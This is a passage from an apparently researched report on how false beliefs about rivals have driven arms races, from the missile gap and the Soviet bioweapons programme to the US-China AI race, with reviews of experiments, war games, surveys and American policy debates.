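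The fear of Soviet missiles made American nuclear weapons less safe. If the Air Force's forecast had been right, the Soviet Union could have damaged most of Strategic Air Command's bases in a first salvo by mid-1961. The command kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. In January 1961, one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. The airborne patrols continued until 1968, even after the estimate had been corrected.

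The Soviet Union took risks too. In October 1960, a new missile exploded on its launch pad, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and many others. Engineers had been repairing the fuelled rocket under pressure to launch it quickly. Soviet leaders knew they were behind, so the hurry did not require a misperception.

### What the Soviet Union did next

Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. The new estimate mattered to him because it meant the Americans knew too, as an American official made clear in a speech in October 1961. A year later, the Soviet Union was installing medium-range missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, but many historians think he also wanted a quick way to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. If so, revealing the true gap may have helped push the weaker side into a gamble, a possibility some formal models of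 disclosure allow for.

The Soviet Union then built ICBMs in large numbers. By Wohlstetter's figures, it had about 200 in 1964–65 and 570 two years later, and it eventually overtook the United States. American officials now underestimated the build-up. In its estimate for 1964, the CIA found no evidence of one, according to *The Decade of Détente* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, later raised the forecast for fiscal year 1968 from at most 582 launchers to between 600 and 700, but the Soviet Union had 720 by October 1967.

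These mistakes were part of a pattern. Wohlstetter compared 51 official forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, made between 1962 and 1971, with later counts. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high in only two cases. For ICBMs, the midpoint averaged two thirds of the true number.

It is unclear how much of the Soviet build-up was a reaction to the American one. Penkovsky had warned in 1961 that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and that September American analysts believed its leaders wanted several hundred as soon as practicable, so a considerable build-up would probably have happened anyway. But by 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBMs, and the size of the American force may partly explain why it built so many more than several hundred.

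McNamara spoke of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon". He expected the Soviet Union to add missiles if the United States built a heavy defence against them (University of Toronto, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, replies that American inaction has not led opponents to hold back, and has sometimes encouraged them to build more. The late 1960s partly support this view, since the Soviet Union kept building after the United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles. However, a country that was behind and wanted only equality would also have kept building for some time.

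Wohlstetter adds that overestimating a rival need not speed up a race. If a threat looks overwhelming, a government may decide that responding would be futile, which was McNamara's main argument against a large missile defence. A government that underestimates a rival may start an ambitious programme that it would have thought hopeless if its estimate had been accurate.

### Biological weapons after 1972

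President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. The United States then destroyed its stocks, and in April 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a convention that banned such weapons. But according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971.

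One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating, and the United States gave them some reason to. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

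Leitenberg has given different accounts of how much the deception mattered. In a 2012 history, he and Raymond Zilinskas suggested that a false belief about American anthrax production may have led the Soviet Union to massively expand its own anthrax programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the book more cautiously, reporting that the deception may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. In 2014, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention.

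These accounts are compatible if the deception influenced how much anthrax the programme produced but not whether the programme continued. Researchers have found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers they have obtained, but those papers go back only to 1986, so they cannot settle the matter.

Scientists in the Soviet laboratories wrongly believed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had all attended briefings where the KGB told them this and said the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known better but may not have told others. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped to secure money for weapons.

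The programme also had causes independent of US actions. It began in 1928, when no other country had one. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science was far behind. He reportedly said the party leadership would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. Zilinskas calls Soviet distrust of Nixon's decision an important factor but does not list it separately among the six main reasons for the expansion. Those reasons include the army's interest in new Western technology and the good chance of keeping the work secret.

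Public writing may also have contributed. In 1970, an American army journal published an article on "ethnic weapons" that would harm only people of certain races. Zilinskas believes it reached Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet programme. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same about an American one. Zilinskas has no document showing that they did, but a country's public discussion of a weapon could easily mislead a rival in this way.

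The United States tried to correct the false belief, with little success. It let the press watch the destruction of its weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. Destroying weapons signals restraint by giving up real capability, but it can't prove that there are none elsewhere, and Soviet officials could claim that the work had moved to universities and companies. American restraint may have made cheating more attractive, because the Soviet Union would have weapons that nobody else was preparing against.

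Western governments also failed to grasp the size of the Soviet programme until a laboratory director defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but the programme continued.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. By the usual account, workers had failed to replace a filter, which could have happened without an arms race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said they put performance ahead of safety partly because the United States might catch up. If that is right, they gave up precautions to stay ahead of a country that had already left the race.

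### How far the cases apply to AI

These cases cannot show how often wrong estimates drive arms races, because people remember large mistakes or frightening consequences and seldom write about years when analysts were right and nothing happened. Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts are a fairer sample, but they begin in 1962, just after the missile gap had closed, so they omit the largest overestimates. The cases are also not independent, since Sputnik helped produce the missile gap, and Wohlstetter suggests that embarrassment over the gap encouraged the underestimates of the 1960s.

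The missile build-up is also a poor analogy for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish contests to accumulate existing weapons, where the main dangers are war and waste, from races to develop a new technology, where the work itself can cause a disaster. Developing the atomic bomb and genetically engineered pathogens is closer to AI in this respect. Even in these cases, the archives document what governments believed about their rivals much better than which precautions they skipped as a result.

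Companies have different motives from governments. The United States could have cancelled many of its planned missiles when it learned how few the Soviet Union had, since missiles are only useful against a rival. An AI company that learns its rival is a year behind still has customers to win and investors to satisfy, so correcting its estimate might slow it even less than it slowed the United States.

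Competitors can buy and test a rival's AI product, so a mistake about it as large as the missile gap could hardly last for years. Such a mistake could more easily last if it concerned a model that a company uses only internally, or a secret government project. Analysts settled the missile gap by counting launchers in satellite photographs, but a photograph of a data centre does not show how capable the systems inside are.

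## Experiments, surveys and war games

Researchers can test on a small scale how beliefs about a rival affect decisions, by giving comparable volunteers different information about the rival and recording what they choose. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, because we can't observe, for example, how many missiles the United States would have built if its missile-gap estimates had been accurate. However, the experiments and games closest to the AI race have mostly varied something else, such as the size of the risk, so they test only parts of the claim that false beliefs lower safety.

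### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies in a technological race. They played in pairs, and in every round both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move advanced a company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company that advanced further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Unsafe moves also earned more points during the race. Against a Safe rival, for example, an Unsafe move earned 2.4 points and a Safe move earned 1.

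Only winners and tied players risked a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between groups. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. A player's share of Safe moves is therefore close to the safety level in the formal models, except that a setback hurt nobody else.

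The last two columns of the table follow from the rules for a race of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Players | Average share of Unsafe moves | Expected points if both always play Safe | Expected points if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe play.

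Under the rules, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize against a rival that always plays Safe, which may partly explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one such move in nine rounds brings only a 10% chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie. So each player has a reason to be slightly less careful than the other, much as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

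Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later. In a simple comparison, its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than players in the other groups. But 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The differences were no longer significant in regressions that covered 2,888 decisions by 338 players and controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

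After these results, the researchers looked for anything else that predicted Unsafe play, and the best predictor was the rival's last move. In their fullest models, when a player had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.6). This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The result is weaker in the type of model they had registered in advance, where the coefficient is 0.28 (enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%) and just misses statistical significance. This model gives every pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, which may absorb some of the effect the players had on each other.

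The evidence about falling behind is less solid than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. When a player had just played Unsafe, the summed coefficients show the opposite pattern, with players further ahead slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

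Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the results with an evolutionary model in which some players copy their rival's last move. They also warn that the regressions do not isolate cause and effect, because the rival's moves were partly responses to the player's earlier ones. A company that cut corners and then saw its rival do the same might continue because of the rival's move or because it was already inclined to cut corners.

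A larger problem is that players in this experiment could not misperceive the state of the race, because the screen showed their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a rival that really is cutting corners. A false report of an Unsafe move might have the same effect, but players might also discount a report they could not check. A survey after the race asked whether players had expected their rival to choose Safe or Unsafe more often. By then they had seen what the rival did, so their answers are a poor guide to what they believed at the start.

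### War games

Role-playing games allow the rumours and deception that this experiment excluded. In *Intelligence Rising*, which dates from 2018, players run governments and companies such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu as they try to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Its evidence comes from the game's three senior facilitators, who recalled recurring events with help from an expert in structured interviews.

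Companies in the games tended to stress safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Spying was widespread. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

Players also tended to portray China as at least as careful as the United States. The facilitators describe China in the games as generally more consistent and rational in reducing risk, while elections disrupted long-term American planning. These portrayals are evidence of how the players imagined China, but very little evidence of how Beijing behaves. They do suggest that players can end up in a race even if they do not think the rival is reckless. However, the designers built the game around conditions resembling a race,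 partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and giving players a company and a list of competitors strongly hints that they should race.

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises come closer to the problem of judging a rival, because they begin with an intelligence report. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which participants advise the American president. They first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for government support.

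The participants recognised that they had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to get better at doing so. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. This split among people who had read the same report about the same rival fits the formal models in which the perceived danger of AI determines whether restraint is worth trying.

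Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. An exaggerated belief that AGI would be decisive could plausibly weaken precautions in this way. But all six runs began with news of the Chinese programme, so the exercise cannot show what the same people would have advised without that news.

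Role-play is good for revealing what officials might overlook, what information they would ask for and which arguments persuade them, but it is a poor way to estimate how often something would happen. Players in one room influence each other, so a game with twenty participants is closer to one observation than to twenty. The players' careers do not depend on the outcome, and the organisers choose the crisis. A pattern that recurs in 43 games may appear because the groups think alike or because the games share the same rules.

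### What race talk does to public opinion

Surveys can reach far more people and assign them different messages at random. In June 2018, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The survey included an early experiment of this kind, on arms races, which the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. Some respondents read a short news article quoting a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read either a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war or a similar warning in which Stephen Hawking appealed to the common good of humanity. A comparison group read no article.

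All respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Respondents weakly agreed with both, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated, so many people apparently saw no conflict between the statements.

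Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, though the chapter does not specify the scale. The nationalist article and Hawking's appeal made little difference. Every respondent, including those in the comparison group, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" and that both countries were investing billions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more article on people who have already been told there is a race, not the effect of race talk itself. It is also unclear why Musk's warning of catastrophic war worked and Hawking's did not. The speaker may have mattered, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

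In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of either the competition with the United States in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, and more likely to see data as important to Chinese companies' competitiveness in AI. The effect was concentrated among men and college-educated people, and Lee and colleagues think nationalism probably explains it.

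Of these surveys, this one bears most directly on the claim that talk of a race makes people give up protections, and it comes from the country that American commentators usually treat as the rival. But it asked about privacy rather than precautions against a disaster, and someone might hand over more data for the sake of national competitiveness and still want companies to test their systems carefully.

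Research on weapons gives mixed evidence about whether a rival's behaviour matters to the public. Horowitz's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) discusses an experiment in which support for weapons that choose their own targets rose when he presented them as more necessary, for example to protect American troops. In a later lecture, reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said people's moral qualms went away once they heard that America's adversaries were already developing and deploying such weapons. The 2016 results came from a convenience sample, and Horowitz called for more representative surveys.

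A more recent experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, support for the weapons did not differ significantly between scenarios with a terrorist group and those with an aggressive state as the enemy, while information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets influenced people similarly in all four countries. The two experiments are compatible, because hearing that an enemy is hostile is different from hearing that it already has the weapon. The race narrative usually includes both claims, and Horowitz's account suggests that the second may have more effect on support.

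For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. They were surprised to find that respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI. They suggest that some people may see the risks as a reason why their own country needs the technology. Musk's warning seemed to have the opposite effect in 2018, but it described the danger of the race itself, and the researchers measured existing opinions without trying to change them.

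### Safety rules and beliefs about China

Most voters still seem to support AI safety rules when a poll mentions China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll in which most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if this might give China the lead. An earlier poll of 2,299 registered voters, in March 2025, found a majority for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Neither poll shows how many people would have supported the rules if the question hadn't mentioned competition, so mentioning it could have reduced support considerably and still left a majority.

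America's New Majority Project, which publishes polls and advice on using them, reports that a plurality of Americans see Chinese leadership in AI as a greater risk to their safety than rapid development at home. It concludes that the threat of China can soften support for restrictions, but it also describes rapid development as a minority position in its summary. A person can consistently think that Chinese leadership would be the greater danger and still want rules for American companies.

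*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a comparison with other countries, though it does not test the effects of race narratives. In an experiment, respondents in seven countries judged proposals for AI regulation whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. The result in China pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Public preferences can affect a developer's safety level through legislation, but company executives may set it without consulting voters, and survey respondents bear none of the cost of a delayed release.

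In Pew Research Center's 2026 report *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, 12% said the reverse, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were unsure. The strongest public models at the time were American, so the belief that China was ahead is probably wrong if respondents were thinking of those models. It is more defensible if they were thinking of something else, such as how widely each country uses AI.

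Belief in China's strength in AI may predate the current models. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 52% of those asked about China rated its AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States gave its research the same ratings. The Center for the Governance of AI recommended testing how opinions change when people receive accurate information about the two countries' capabilities. Such a test would do much more to correct misperceptions than another article for or against a race.

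Learning more about AI might not calm fears of China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people who said they were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but were neither more nor less worried about Chinese leadership. This is only a correlation, and people who know how to use a chatbot may not know how far ahead a rival is.

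Frightening stories may even raise expectations of cooperation. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot with 42 people, participants put the chance that the United States and China would both pause AI development at 19% with a scenario about an AI-driven conflict, and at 13% without it. With so few participants, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the pilot measured how likely people think it is that both sides will hold back, which the larger surveys mostly did not.

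### How to test a false belief directly

None of these studies gave people a false belief about a rival, corrected it and then measured how careful they became. The race designed by Fernández Domingos and Han could do this with a few changes. The experimenters would hide the rival's moves so that players had to rely on reports, and pay players for accurately guessing what the rival will do. They would also need to change the payoffs, because Unsafe moves earned more in every round whatever the rival did. A correction could change a player's choice in a trust game where the player should be cautious only if at least two-thirds sure that the rival will be cautious too.

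Many experimental economists refuse to lie to participants, but true information can also mislead. Suppose 20% of all earlier players opened with Unsafe, but 60% did in one unusual session. A player who hears only about that session will probably expect a reckless rival. The experimenter could then give the overall figure as the correction.

| Group | First report to both players | Second report, before anyone moves |
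|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% opened with Unsafe | None |
| Alarmed | 60% opened with Unsafe | None |
| One corrected | 60% opened with Unsafe | One player privately learns the 20% figure |
| Both corrected | 60% opened with Unsafe | Both learn the 20% figure and know that the other has |

Comparing the accurate and alarmed groups would show how much the misleading report reduces safety, and the corrected groups would show how much of that loss each correction reverses. If the private correction does little and the public one does a lot, second-order beliefs are the main obstacle. The alarmed group would also provide a small test of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Its players all hear that rivals are reckless, and if 60% of them then open with Unsafe, the misleading figure has become accurate.

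Some pairs should receive the correction only after three rounds, when their rival may already have reacted to the alarm. Others should play a prisoner's dilemma, where a correction should not change the choices of anyone who cares only about points. If players in that game also become more careful, they probably care about something besides their own points, such as treating a decent rival fairly.

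Such an experiment would not be expensive. The gap between the 10% group and the other two in the 2026 experiment was about a third of a standard deviation. Researchers would need at most about 145 pairs in each group, or 1,160 people for the four groups in the table, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Paying them up to £7 each, as Fernández Domingos and Han did, would cost about £8,000, not counting recruitment fees or the extra versions.

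Volunteers playing for a few pounds are poor substitutes for people who run AI companies or advise presidents, so a war game should follow. In the second turn of RAND's scenario, facilitators could tell half the groups that analysts had misread a Chinese budget document and that the $200 billion programme did not exist. They could then count how many emergency measures each group withdrew. The American missile build-up continued after the missile gap was found not to exist. The game would show whether advisers who had just argued for a crash programme would find new reasons to keep it.

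## How the China race story spread in the United States

Researchers have to infer how the story of a race with China affected American AI policy from speeches, lobbying papers and government decisions, because they can't observe what policy would have been without it. There is strong evidence that companies promoted the story, fair evidence that officials came to believe it, and mixed evidence that the government dropped or weakened safety rules because of it.

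### From China's plan to an American "Manhattan Project"

In July 2017, China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The publication Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". They thought the contest mattered at least as much as the space race.

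People were already describing AI as a competition before China released its plan in 2017. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of AI as a contest, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

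Readers could have met the idea more often even as the share of AI articles describing a contest fell. If 30 of 100 AI articles described one in one year and 200 of 1,000 did in a later year, the share would fall by a third while the number rose almost sevenfold. The researchers also counted every kind of contest, including competition between companies, so their figures do not isolate the race with China. Their count ends in 2019, before most of the policies that people now attribute to the race story.

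Other researchers tried to work out which country was ahead. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) mentions one attempt by the Allen Institute, which sorted scientific papers by impact. The paper argues that such counts mean little without an account of how the two research communities are connected, and it questions whether it makes sense to see them as independent competitors at all.

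The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, was more certain, warning in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on these controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission.

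After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, some officials began to worry that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate permanently. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report. The original Manhattan Project spent years racing a German bomb programme that had already shrunk.

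### From the repeal to "whoever wins AI, wins"

Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next day, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the military contractor Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". That July, the administration published its AI Action Plan with the words "Winning the Race" on the cover, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In November, Trump called for one federal standard in place of separate state rules and warned that China could otherwise "easily catch" the United States (IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025)).

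By September 2026, the heads of several leading companies wanted to slow AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns. Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

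Johnson said that AI needed some guardrails and wanted industry leaders to work them out in one big meeting, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Trump also acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. A day later, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Politicians were now using the China argument to resist a slowdown that AI executives had asked for. Amodei still made the argument himself. In the same essay, he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and asked the government to keep its chip restrictions (KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

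### What companies said, and who else said it

Facebook was using China as an argument against regulation by 2018. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate that year, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, he said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. His notes for the hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In 2025, OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid AI deployment.

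Military contractors used the same argument to ask for money. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company, Scale AI, won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim reconstruct this history in *When the chips are down* (April 2026). Lu describes their method in Transformer as tracing how technology companies and investors used the race story to pursue export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The companies' advertisements, white papers and testimony establish what they said and wanted at the time. A history of this kind cannot show what officials would have done if they had never heard the argument, and it provides little evidence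 of how often the same companies argued for something without mentioning China.

CSET's count covers an earlier period but is less open to the charge of cherry-picking, because the researchers searched whole sets of articles. They sorted each use of competition language by whether it was meant to explain the world, motivate a change or criticise the language itself. Most uses were explanations. The Americans who most often used the language to call for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

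Officials also used the story to persuade companies, so it is unlikely that companies simply persuaded Washington to believe it. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper tried to get technology companies to work with the military by warning them about China's ambitions. Companies and officials each had something to gain from the other's alarm, and China really had published an ambitious plan. Companies clearly promoted the story, but the evidence does not show that they invented or disbelieved it.

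Several of the people who tell this history have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. Coefficient Giving has also funded CSET and RAND, which Lu names among the groups that shaped Biden's China policy. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay urged a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy, now runs a hedge fund of more than $1.5 billion that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He profits if others accept his forecast, though he may have invested because he believed it himself.

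### What officials believed

The most direct evidence that officials believed the race story is a January 2025 Axios report, which Amadori and colleagues quote. Its reporters wrote that Biden's senior officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but were "unusually blunt in private" that they judged every move by whether it kept China from winning. Private remarks to reporters are better evidence than speeches, but they are still made to an audience, and these officials might have wanted to look tough as they left office.

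The export controls on chips are stronger evidence that the government wasn't repeating the race story only to please industry, because they hurt American companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that the controls closed off a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy.

But the chip controls show only that officials feared Chinese AI, not that they expected the first country to reach AGI to win everything. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, the interviewer recalls that part of the original justification was that the chips could directly help China's military. Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and now works for Anthropic, argues that Chinese cloud companies already serve the country's security agencies and would obviously sell them AI too. Both are reasons to withhold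 chips even if nobody in Beijing is trying to build AGI.

Trump's beliefs are harder to infer. In the same summer that it published "Winning the Race", his administration dismayed many national security experts by letting Nvidia resume sales of some chips to China. He may think that selling chips helps America win, or he may not take his own slogan literally. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. If she is right, some officials who talk about a race do so to pass measures they already wanted.

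Members of the administration also disagree with each other. After Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order in May 2026, Serena Booth, a computer scientist and former Senate adviser, blamed the confusion on competing factions (AP's *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology*). Correcting a false belief about China might change one faction's position without changing the policy.

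### What happened to safety rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes the race story as an argument for the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the view that extra months of speed are worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules, and Democrats who also wanted to beat China but thought well-designed rules could help. His examples show that the race story was common in both parties, but that only some of those who used it wanted fewer rules.

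Officials who cite China when they remove a rule might have removed it anyway. Biden's 2023 order required developers of sufficiently capable AI systems to share safety test results with the government before release. The Trump administration repealed the order, saying such requirements were "onerous" and threatened American leadership in technology. But Trump had promised to undo Biden's AI rules, and new presidents often repeal a rival's orders, so the repeal is weak evidence that fear of China was decisive.

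Appeals to the race with China have also failed. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the country would lose an arms race to China without it. The House passed the ban, but Congress did not enact it. The AI Now Institute reports that opponents of a federal privacy law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability all invoked the race. But Congress often fails to pass such bills for other reasons, and none of these bills was mainly about preventing an AI disaster.

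A dispute in the spring of 2026 is better evidence, because Trump gave his reason at the time. His administration had drafted an order under which developers would voluntarily give the government their most advanced models before release. The draft allowed 14 to 90 days for testing, according to a New York Times report cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). On 21 May, Trump postponed the signing hours before it was due to take place. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he would do nothing to endanger that lead.

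Commercial pressure probably mattered too. Musk, Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly lobbied against the order, telling Trump that the system could slow a technology that had become integral to the American economy, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop AI, and Sacks has a venture capital firm. An earlier version would have made participation compulsory, so the administration had already weakened the plan before the final dispute.

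By 2 June, Trump had issued an order after all. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Concern about China may therefore have helped to delay the order by 12 days and cut the longest testing period from 90 days to 30. But fear of cyberattacks, especially after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, had pushed the administration towards more oversight than it had wanted in 2025. By late June, some people in the industry were hoping for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

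The September dispute was about rules that did not yet exist. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive, and considers major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. The China argument makes inaction easier to defend, but a divided Congress might not have acted even without it.

### One story, opposite policies

People have used the race with China to justify policies that contradict each other.

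| Policy | How it is supposed to help against China | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chip exports | Leaves Chinese developers short of computing power | American AI developers gain, Nvidia loses |
| Allow chip exports | Keeps other countries using American technology | Nvidia gains |
| Loosen or override AI rules | Lets American developers move faster | AI developers gain |
| Spend more on military AI | Gets AI into the armed forces sooner | Contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI gain |
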